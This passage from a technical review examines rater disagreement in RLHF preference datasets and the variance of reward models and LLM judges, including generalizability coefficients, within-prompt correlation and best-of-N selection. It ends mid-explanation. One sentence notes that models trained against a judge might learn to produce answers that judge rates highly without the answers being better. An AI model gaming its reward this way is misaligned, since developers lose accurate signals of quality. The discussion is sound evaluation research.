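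Agreement also depends on which attribute raters are scoring. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared individual HelpSteer2 raters with the others who scored the same response. Reliability was 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, but 0.44 for verbosity, 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. If nearly all the responses are coherent, there is little real variation for raters to agree about, so reliability for coherence could be low even if raters judge it similarly.

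Zhang and colleagues also counted "diverging preferences", meaning pairs where raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had a significant preference. For HelpSteer2, they took the difference between a rater's helpfulness scores for the two responses and treated 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

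These percentages depend partly on the number of raters. If every rater has a 20% chance of choosing the less popular response, two raters will disagree 32% of the time, but a group of four will have at least one dissenter 59% of the time. HelpSteer2 is also harder to compare because it added raters only where the first three disagreed.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Jha found that the two experts on a MultiPref pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict. To compare experts with crowdworkers, Jha used the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. These pairs are probably easier than the rest, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum.

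Despite these conflicts, both groups' votes produced the same ranking of the six language models that wrote the responses. Averaging over thousands of pairs cancels much of the conflict, though Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would change with a probability of 0.86. Best-of-N sampling picks a response to each prompt separately, so it doesn't average across prompts.

Near-ties don't seem to explain the conflict either. Jha sorted the pairs by how much the two models that wrote the responses differed in overall quality. The experts' and crowdworkers' majorities differed on 48.1% of pairs from closely matched models and 51.4% of pairs from the most unequal ones. If raters disagreed mainly because two answers were about equally good, the second figure should have been lower. The test is rough because a better model doesn't always write the better answer.

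*RE-PO* (2025) estimated each MultiPref rater's reliability while training language models on the data. It found a large group of reliable raters and a smaller group whose labels the method gave less weight. A rater with a low estimate isn't necessarily careless, because a careful person with unusual tastes also disagrees with the majority.

### What do they disagree about?

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories for the causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the categories consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

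| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
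| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Response length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on the factors to consider, and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. Underspecified prompts are another cause. For example, a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server can reasonably be read in more than one way. One response described how robust and scalable the server was, while the other printed a command prompt ready for input.

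Safety refusals and conflicts between two refusals appear only in MultiPref. That dataset includes prompts from a collection Anthropic made for training harmless assistants, so the difference may come from the choice of prompts rather than the raters. A company whose users mostly ask for code could expect yet another mix of disagreements.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. More careful rating would reduce disagreement caused by some raters missing a mistake, but not disagreement over whether a recipe needs headings.

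Their evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. When one answer is seven times as long as the other, verbosity seems a natural explanation even if one rater actually clicked the wrong button. The researchers' own labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The samples were also small, at 50 to 100 pairs, so a share of 20% has a standard error of four to six percentage points. The study does show that raters usually had something real to disagree about, which pure label noise would not explain.

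### Do raters agree with themselves?

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for cases in which one person happened to rate the same exchange more than once. One person typed "Hello" on three occasions, received the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that in 25 of these the rater had no real opinion, often because the exchange was too trivial. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. These classifications are the researchers' own interpretations.

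It is uncertain how common such inconsistency is. The main text reports a difference of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%), but a robustness check in the same paper puts the share at about 55% of 43,933 pairs. PRISM users often saw several models answer the same prompt, so a search that matches only the prompts could mistake a real difference between two answers for inconsistency. The 20% figure is therefore safer to use.

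Nobody rated a prompt twice in PluriHarms, so Ghafouri and colleagues took prompts they considered equivalent despite different wording and compared each rater's marks on them. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the two marks differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

They also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and each harm theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

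inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's marks within the theme / average variance of equally large random groups of that rater's marks.

A ratio of 1 means a person's marks vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. Lower values supposedly indicate more stable preferences, and most raters averaged below 1.

The ratio is a poor substitute for asking raters the same question twice, because prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater gives 10 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 90 to a request for methods, while another gives 80 to both. The first rater gets the higher ratio for noticing a real difference. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm marks 13.2 points higher on average, perhaps partly because some of them reacted to the topic rather than to each prompt.

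Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts, but the effect looks smaller in their appendix. They simulated panels of five raters and compared the verdicts of panels drawn from all raters with those of panels drawn from one half. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported figure seems to combine the two, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Even the 11.3% probably isn't due entirely to inconsistency, because removing half the raters at random would also move some prompts across the 50-point threshold.

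In the study, raters' age, education, income, politics, social media use and psychological measures explained little or none of the variation in the ratio. A mixed model put the variance between harm themes at 0.036, the variance between raters at 0.008 and the remainder at 0.026, so how evenly a person marks a set of prompts depends much more on the theme than on who the person is. With 97 raters, the analysis could have missed small effects of traits, but it found none large enough to help a developer choose raters in advance.

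### Could working conditions shift everyone's judgments?

Random inconsistency averages out over many raters. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long exposure to distressing material, low pay and time pressure might lead raters to favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Raters who work for the same company under the same conditions might all shift in that direction, and averaging their ratings would not remove the bias.

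In their model, if a share *f* of judgments comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of response by δ, the overall probability rises by *f*δ. With *f* = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a response's win rate would rise from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift, so it is a common-mode error.

Shared conditions can also make a panel look more informative than it is. If a thousand raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. These values are illustrative, and according to the paper they come from, nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters of language models.

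No one has tested the hypothesis on rater data. The paper contains predictions, an audit procedure and a plan for a pilot study, which would examine the emotional style of three versions of one language model rather than rater behavior. A direct test would require tracking raters over time, including what they had seen and how long they had worked. Companies hold most such records, but one of the DICES datasets includes a time stamp for each judgment and might show whether safety ratings drift during a session.

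### Variance components by prompt type

No published study appears to give a full set of variance components for MultiPref, HelpSteer2 or a similar preference dataset, either overall or by type of prompt. Developers could use these to see how much of the variation comes from raters, and whether that share is larger for creative writing, say, than for factual questions. The available results answer only parts of these questions.

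Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the share of variation in ratings that lies between prompts. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2 the share is close to zero, so pooling prompts should not inflate the reliability of those ratings. For complexity it is 0.64, because some questions call for more complex answers than others. In the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response, the share for helpfulness was about 0.25. If the same person rated all the answers to a prompt, that figure would partly reflect how harsh the person was.

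*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) comes closest to a complete analysis, though its task is far from ordinary chatbot use. Three people rated the emojis that language models chose to match sentences. Differences in raters' harshness made up 29.1% of the random variation, raters' different reactions to particular sentences 22.9%, and differences between sentences only 7.3%. Another 32.6% was residual. Both rater effects would cancel if the same people compared several answers to one sentence, but the residual would not. With only three raters, the estimate for harshness is very imprecise, and removing any one of them could change which language model ranked first.

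In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that raters' harm ratings varied more for prompts of middling to high harm than for clearly benign ones. Part of this difference could come from the scale, since ratings close to 0 have little room to vary. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variance in ratings, while traits of the raters explained 2.3%, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. These figures are not variance components, so raters may differ greatly in harshness even if their age and politics barely predict it.

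MultiPref includes prompts and rater identifiers, so researchers can already fit separate mixed models for different types of prompt. To separate opinions from slips in the variation these models leave unexplained, they would also need the same raters to judge some items more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that raters repeat 5% to 8% of their items, preferably in a different session.

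## How does a reward model's own variation divide between prompts, responses and repeated runs?

The variance model for human ratings also applies to machine scores, but its parts change meaning. Raters cause most of the error in human ratings, whereas a reward model is a single network that computes one number from a prompt and a response. Scoring the same response again gives the same number, apart from rounding. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three reward models on a different type of graphics processor, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher. For seven reward models, differences between three paraphrases of the user's prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores.

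An ordinary reward model's score therefore has only three terms:

score = mean + prompt + response within prompt

The decomposition no longer has rater terms or a remainder, so a generalizability coefficient that counts only variation between repeated runs as error would be almost exactly 1.

Judges, which are language models that read an instruction and write a mark or verdict, have more sources of variation. Their scores can depend on the wording of the instruction and on the judging model. Scores can also vary between runs, because judges usually generate text by random sampling. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three recent models grade the same 100 answers to finance and law questions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same total in all four runs for 76% of the answers, Claude Opus 5 for 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40%.

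### The free constant

Bradley–Terry training uses only score differences within a prompt, so adding a different constant *c*(*x*) to all the scores for each prompt *x* doesn't change the training loss. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to one prompt 1 and 3, and two answers to another prompt 2 and 4. Differences between the prompts make up 20% of the variance. Adding 10 to both scores for the second prompt raises that share to 97%, but the model fits the raters' choices just as well. The between-prompt variance of a reward model trained this way may therefore be meaningless.

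Training on marks removes this freedom because the usual loss, the squared difference between the score and the mark, penalizes any gap between a prompt's average score and its average mark.

Differences between prompts account for a larger share of the variance in reward scores than in human ratings. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 45% to 65% of the variance in the scores of 18 reward models and judges lay between prompts, compared with 26% for human ratings of helpfulness. On HelpSteer2, the share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and close to zero for human ratings. Rater noise may explain some of the gap on HelpSteer. Only one person rated each response, and a rater's errors add variance within prompts, which lowers the between-prompt share. Correcting for this raises the human figure to between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable a single rater is.

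The free constant can't be the only cause, though. On HelpSteer2, the shares for the three reward models trained on marks (34% to 57%) overlap with those for the three trained on choices (45% to 64%). Some of the variation comes from the responses, since answers to one prompt share a topic and often a style. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the scores still clustered by original prompt. The reward models also gave answers to longer prompts lower scores on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human raters found those answers about equally helpful.

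### Choosing data across prompts

The constant has no effect on best-of-N, but it matters when a developer pools responses to thousands of prompts and keeps the best 30% for training. A large constant can lead the developer to keep every response to one prompt and none to another.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed their evaluation protocol, Poolwise, for this kind of selection. They took 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of 12 other responses that two small language models had written to the same prompt. If the differences between prompts had been pure noise, this subtraction should have improved the selection.

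Instead it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That is a large loss, because selecting by the original scores had improved on random selection by only 0.37 to 0.50 points. For the reward model with the largest loss, the subtraction replaced half the selected responses. Raters had given the new responses an average of 2.65 and the ones they replaced 3.31.

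The subtraction did harm because some HelpSteer prompts have better answers overall, and the original scores partly reflected this. A prompt's average score correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. After the subtraction, the best of four poor answers could displace the second best of four good ones. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores, but in practice that constant contains some information about quality, probably because similar features separate good answers from bad ones across prompts.

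Developers can get more of this information by including each prompt's average rating in the training loss. The researchers fine-tuned pairs of models that differed only in whether the loss included this average. When the larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, were used to select data, including it raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points. But the models trained without it were slightly better at comparing answers to the same prompt, which is what best-of-N requires, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%.

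It is less clear that better-rated data produce a better language model. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained models on data filtered with and without the subtraction and found no difference in the results.

Fixed score cut-offs also depend on the constant. A cut-off that kept 30% of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models. A developer who wants to block every answer below a certain score would have to reset the cut-off for each new population of prompts.

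### Good correlations and poor choices

Pooling prompts can make a judge look better at best-of-N than it is, just as it can inflate the reliability of human ratings. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data. Many developers would consider a judge with that correlation good enough to use.

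The judge picked the best answer only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its choices achieved 21% of the possible improvement over random selection, a measure Landesberg calls recovery. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's marks and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore contributes only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation, and the other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts. A judge that gave the same mark to every answer to a given prompt could have had a respectable overall correlation but been useless for best-of-N, which depends on ranking answers to the same prompt.

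Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation was lower within prompts than overall for every judge, but the size of the drop varied. The overall correlation also depends on the choice of candidates. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt in the main test, it rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling the serious answers apart. In a pilot where all the candidates came from one language model, as in ordinary best-of-N, the overall correlation was 0.70 and the recovery was 2.2%, but the recovery figure is very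 uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

Ties accounted for some of the poor choices. GPT-5 could give any mark from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave both answers the same mark in two thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it which of two answers was better, recovery on a set of 7,000 pairs rose from 21% to 61%. But comparing every pair among four candidates takes more computation, and in a stricter test that accounted for this, comparisons did worse than marks.

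Developers of reward models are less likely to make this mistake, because the usual benchmarks already compare answers to the same prompt. But those benchmarks don't test comparisons across prompts, which is a problem when developers select data.

### Treating judges as raters

Several researchers have run G-studies in which language-model judges replace human raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two human raters with seven language models on 120 texts, made up of two stories and two email replies from each of 30 students of Chinese. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the language models.

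The language models differed less than the humans in overall harshness, but they disagreed more about which students wrote well. For the stories, the remainder was 0.311 for the language models and 0.068 for the humans. Harshness cancels in a ranking, so the language model panel was less reliable even though its harshness was more uniform. A panel of one human and two language models was more reliable than a panel of three language models. The sample was small and the models (ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, so the 0.71 is weak evidence about current judges.

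Knowing which part of the judging process causes the most error is more useful for choosing among answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, asked three judges whether 141 responses to hazardous prompts were safe. Each judge classified every response eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), giving 50,760 verdicts. Disagreement between judges about particular responses made up 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%.

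The 43.9% comes from a few borderline cases, because 94% of the verdicts were "safe" and the judges agreed on most responses. It rises to 87% when the analysis uses the log-odds scale. Weak judges don't seem to cause the disagreement. In a separate check, disagreement's share was 60.6% for three leading models and 23.8% for a panel that mixed leading and cheaper models.

Messing's five versions were a language model's paraphrases, which may be more alike than instructions written by different people. Wording also matters more for some judges than others. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typos, line breaks and synonyms to judges' instructions. They measured how much this changed the spread of estimated quality among responses with the same mark, and treated a variation below 10% as acceptable. For helpfulness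 on HelpSteer2, the variation was 3% for Gemini 2.5, 8% for GPT-4o and 30% for GPT-4o-mini.

These results suggest that repeating one judge is a poor use of a budget. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows why by simulating the marks three models give to 120 short texts, with four prompt wordings and five runs. The figures don't describe any real judge, but the same calculation can be applied to real ones. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient for a single mark is only 0.74 if other models and wordings would have been equally acceptable.

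| Design | Marks per text | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 model, 1 run | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 wording, 1 model, 5 runs | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 wordings, 1 model, 1 run | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 wording, 3 models, 1 run | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 wordings, 2 models, 1 run | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 wordings, 3 models, 1 run | 12 | 0.93 |

An analyst who reports 0.93 from repeated runs alone counts one model's idiosyncratic scoring of a text as part of that text's quality.

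Variation across judges and settings can also indicate which verdicts are wrong. Messing compared 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature with the majority vote of nine people on 50 texts about political institutions. Accuracy was lower on texts where the combinations varied more, with a correlation of −0.68. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because the variance of a two-way verdict is highest when the combinations split evenly, and an even split means an accuracy near 50%. But the data also show that the combinations were rarely unanimous and wrong. That could easily change on a task where the judges share a bias.

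### Separating stable differences from judge noise

Developers also use judges to supply rewards during training. In one common method, a judge checks each response against a rubric, which lists criteria such as "advises the user to see a doctor" written for that prompt. The judge marks each criterion yes or no, and the reward is a weighted average of those marks. If some responses pass a criterion and others fail it, the responses may really differ, or the judge may be guessing.

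Yin and colleagues separate the two by asking the judge several times. Let *q* be the probability that the judge passes a given response on a given criterion. Across responses, the variance of a single verdict is

Var(*q*) + E[*q*(1 − *q*)],

where the first term is stable differences between responses and the second is the judge's inconsistency. Take a criterion for which half the responses have *q* = 0.9 and the other half *q* = 0.1. The stable part is 0.16 and the noise 0.09. For another criterion, every response has *q* = 0.5, so the stable part is zero and the noise 0.25. With one verdict per response, both criteria pass about half the responses and have a variance of 0.25, so nobody could tell them apart.

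Averaging five verdicts per response cuts the noise variance to a fifth. Stable differences between responses then account for 90% of the variance in the averages for the first criterion and still none for the second. Yin and colleagues estimate this share for every criterion from 16 responses to the prompt. They drop a criterion from the reward unless the share has at least a 55% probability of being one half or more, but they always keep criteria that are heavily weighted or have too little evidence.

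On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, more than 40% of the criteria received unstable verdicts during training. Dropping unreliable criteria raised the average score across five test sets by 3.09 points for a 4-billion-parameter language model and by 3.66 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. The comparison models were also trained on rewards averaged over repeated verdicts, so the gain came from dropping those criteria, not from the extra judging. Dropping the same proportion of criteria at random lowered the scores.

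The same judge model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so the trained models might have learned to produce answers which that judge scores highly, without the answers being better. A blind comparison reduces this concern, because human experts preferred the filtered model's answer in 72 of 100 medical cases and the unfiltered model's in 9. In finance and law the counts were 79 and 18. The benefit depends on the threshold, since the gain was at most 0.56 points at 40%, and at 70% the scores fell below those without a filter because the stricter filter also removed useful criteria.

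The paper's most striking result is harder to accept. After filtering, the main judge's agreement with experts on the finance and law questions rose from 72% to 96%, and its wrong verdicts fell from 28% of all items to 2%. But the filter dropped only 15% of the items, so it could not have removed that many errors alone. The experts could also label an item "drop" when assessing the filtered rewards but not the unfiltered ones, so the before and after figures aren't directly comparable.

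### Repeatable and wrong

The easiest way to make a judge consistent is to turn off random sampling, so that it always writes the most probable next word. Yin and colleagues found that this made verdicts more stable but reduced agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with letting the judge reason at length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges across about 541,000 judgements and found that those with high test–retest reliability were often severely biased towards answers in a particular position.

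Different judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with classifiers that output only a probability for each permitted mark. On criteria with ordered marks, the two types agreed with each other more than with human labels, and more capable models from the same companies repeated the errors. Kishore built a similar fault into the simulated data by giving longer texts extra credit in the machine marks but not in the human ones. The averaged machine marks still had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human average. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between machine and human marks with text length.

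A reward model that outputs one number gives the same score every time it is run on the same prompt and response, even if the score is wrong. If it overrates long answers, it will overrate them by the same amount on every run. Its variance over repeated runs is zero, so a developer who used that variance as the penalty *u* in pessimistic selection would subtract nothing from any score. The spread of its scores doesn't help either, because differences between prompts cancel in best-of-N and differences within a prompt determine the ranking that may be wrong.

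## Are reward models wrong where raters disagree?

Repeated scoring can't reveal a reward model's errors, so researchers compare its scores with human labels it wasn't trained on. When raters disagree, those labels conflict, and the result depends on how researchers define an error.

Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a reward model gives A a 95% chance of being preferred. If the goal is to predict one rater's choice, A is the best prediction, and it will be wrong for one rater in four. If the goal is to match the population, the model's estimate is 20 percentage points above the correct 75%. A developer who considers both opinions legitimate might object to the model clearly favoring either answer, even if it predicted 75%.

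Whether a reward model is wrong also depends on whose preferences the developer wants it to match. Jha found that MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers sometimes prefer opposite answers. On those pairs, a reward model that matched one group perfectly would be wrong about the other. Raters may also interpret the criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent in their ratings, but the average of their marks measures neither quality.

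### The ceiling on measured accuracy

If a share *p* of raters prefers answer A to answer B, a model that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a share *p* or 1 − *p* of them, whichever is larger. No model that sees only the prompt and the two answers can do better. If a quarter of raters dissent on every pair, the highest possible accuracy is 75%. It is also 75% if 95% of raters agree on half the pairs and 55% agree on the other half. A reward model with 70% accuracy on either test can improve by at most 5 points.

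A model that also knew each rater's tastes could do better, but its accuracy would be limited by how consistently each rater chooses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This implies that the model's maximum accuracy is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if people choose their usual favorite 80% of the time on every pair, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It is 68% if they are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Ten people are too few for a precise figure. Choices were least stable when a rater had called one answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a strong preference, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the closest decisions.

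The expected correlation between a model and a panel's average rating also has a ceiling, the square root of the panel's reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) calculates this ceiling for images that people rated for how safe they looked. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138. With 7.4 ratings per image, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.54 for the average, so the ceiling is 0.737. The model's correlation was 0.262, about a third of the ceiling, so noisy ratings were not the main reason it was low. The same calculation for MultiPref's four raters gives a ceiling of √0.59, or 0.77.

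Small panels make the accuracy ceiling look higher than it is. If five people each toss a coin, the majority result averages 69% of the tosses, although nobody could predict the tosses more than half the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) argues that earlier work on disagreement neglected the bias from estimating it with few raters.

### Reward models on diverging pairs

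Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are less decisive when raters disagree. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either one aggregated label per item or every rater's label. They then took at least 500 held-out pairs from each dataset and measured how strongly each model favored the answer it scored higher. The table gives the average probability assigned to the favored answer for the Bradley–Terry models, and the average gap between the two answers' scores for the regression models, which learn from marks.

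| Type of pair | MultiPref, aggregated labels (probability) | MultiPref, all labels (probability) | HelpSteer2, aggregated labels (score gap) | HelpSteer2, all labels (score gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Most raters see a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Preferences diverge | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Raters significantly prefer opposite answers | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

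The models' confidence was lower when most raters saw a tie, but hardly lower when raters disagreed about the winner. Another version of the paper gives larger gaps for the regression model trained on aggregated labels, 1.57 on agreed pairs and 1.22 on diverging ones. The second gap is 78% of the first, compared with 87% in the table. Training on every label lowered the models' confidence by similar amounts on all types of pair, rather than mainly on diverging ones.

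A small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses is a poor sign that raters disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that raters disagree on has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair that they agree on. Random guessing would give 0.5. Their own models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two published reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.49 and 0.40.

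Language-model judges were just as decisive when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner for 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed ones. When one answer in a diverging pair complied with the request and the other refused, the judge usually favored compliance, choosing the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

These results don't show that the models mispredicted the population's preferences, because four raters are too few to establish whether the population is divided. If 80% of people prefer A, the four may be unanimous or split, and a perfect model would assign A a probability of 80% in both cases. The average of 66% on diverging MultiPref pairs, after training on all labels, could be about right. The models' decisiveness on pairs that provoke strong, opposed preferences may not be an error either, since two very different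 answers can produce both a large score gap and strong opinions. To find out whether a gap is too large, researchers need to compare it with the population's average preference.

### Accuracy by agreement and prompt type

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports model accuracy at each level of rater agreement, though for images rather than text. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared posters, logos and other designs made by four image generators. The researchers trained a small preference model on these choices and tested it on held-out pairs.

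| Vote among five designers | Share of pairs | Model's agreement with the majority | Average designer's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 65% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 47% | 60% | 60% |

The model's accuracy barely rose as agreement among the five designers increased. In 35% of the pairs where all five chose the same image, the model chose the other one. A few of the unanimous pairs may have been unanimous by chance, since five people choosing at random would all agree 6% of the time. But the model was probably wrong in most of the pairs where it differed from all five designers, and disagreement among them could not have flagged any of these errors.

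Zhu and colleagues treat the last column, 74% overall, as a human ceiling, which puts their model 13 points below a typical designer. That comparison favors the designers, because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. On a 3–2 split, the designers' average agreement with the majority is always 60%. Comparing each designer with the other four instead, and counting a tie as half, gives about 60% overall for the designers and 58% for the model.

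In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected much denser ratings for text. Twenty-five people rated each response, with 15 responses for each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models. The correlations were substantially lower among the responses that people disagreed about most, and also among responses of similar average quality.

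This seems to show that reward models make larger errors where people disagree, but a correlation, like a generalizability coefficient, also falls when the responses differ less in quality. Suppose a model's error variance is always 0.25. The correlation is √(0.40/0.65) = 0.78 if the responses' true average marks have a variance of 0.40, but √(0.05/0.30) = 0.41 if that variance is 0.05. Responses with high disagreement probably have a narrow range of averages, because an average close to 1 or 5 leaves little room to disagree. The lower correlation is still a problem for best-of-N, which often has to choose among responses of similar quality.

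Accuracy by prompt type is also hard to interpret. *DualEval* (2026) tested one proprietary and one public reward model on pairs for which people had picked a winner.

| Prompt type | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Both models did best on math. They may be better at judging math, or people may agree more about which math answer is right, which would raise the highest score a model could reach. On coding, the public model scored 17 points lower than the other model on the same labels, so a limit set by rater disagreement can't explain that gap.

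### Separating model error from rater noise

If several people rate the same response, developers can estimate a model's error without mistaking rater noise for it. Let *m* be the average mark the whole population of raters would give a response, and let *r* be the reward model's score on the same scale. The model's error is *e* = *r* − *m*. Now divide the people who rated the response into two halves at random. Their average marks are *m* + *n*₁ and *m* + *n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are noise from having so few raters. The gaps between the model's score and the two averages are

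*g*₁ = *e* − *n*₁ and *g*₂ = *e* − *n*₂.

The average of *g*₁² over many responses is E[*e*²] + E[*n*₁²], which mixes the model's error with the raters' noise. The average of the product *g*₁*g*₂ is just E[*e*²], because the noise in each half is unrelated to the model's error and to the noise in the other half.

Suppose six people rate each response, three in each half. The mean squared gap between the model's score and one half's average is 0.55, and the mean product of the model's gaps to the two halves is 0.25. The model's mean squared error is therefore 0.25, which is a typical error of about half a mark, and the noise in one half's average is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. Averaging all six raters would halve the noise to 0.15, but comparing the model with that average would still give a mean squared error of 0.40.

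The product for one response is an unreliable estimate of its squared error. If the model's score is 4.0 and the halves average 3.4 and 3.0, the gaps are 0.6 and 1.0 and the product is 0.60. If the halves average 4.5 and 3.7, the gaps are −0.5 and 0.3 and the product is −0.15. A squared error can't be negative, but the negative products have to stay in the average to cancel positive ones that arise by chance. The method can therefore estimate the average squared error for a group of responses, but it can't supply a penalty for each candidate.

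How the raters are split into halves doesn't matter much. Averaging the products over all pairs of different raters gives the same result as squaring the gap to the full panel's average and subtracting the squared standard error. In the example, that is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25.

To compare prompt types, a developer averages the products separately for each type. These invented figures show why this is useful:

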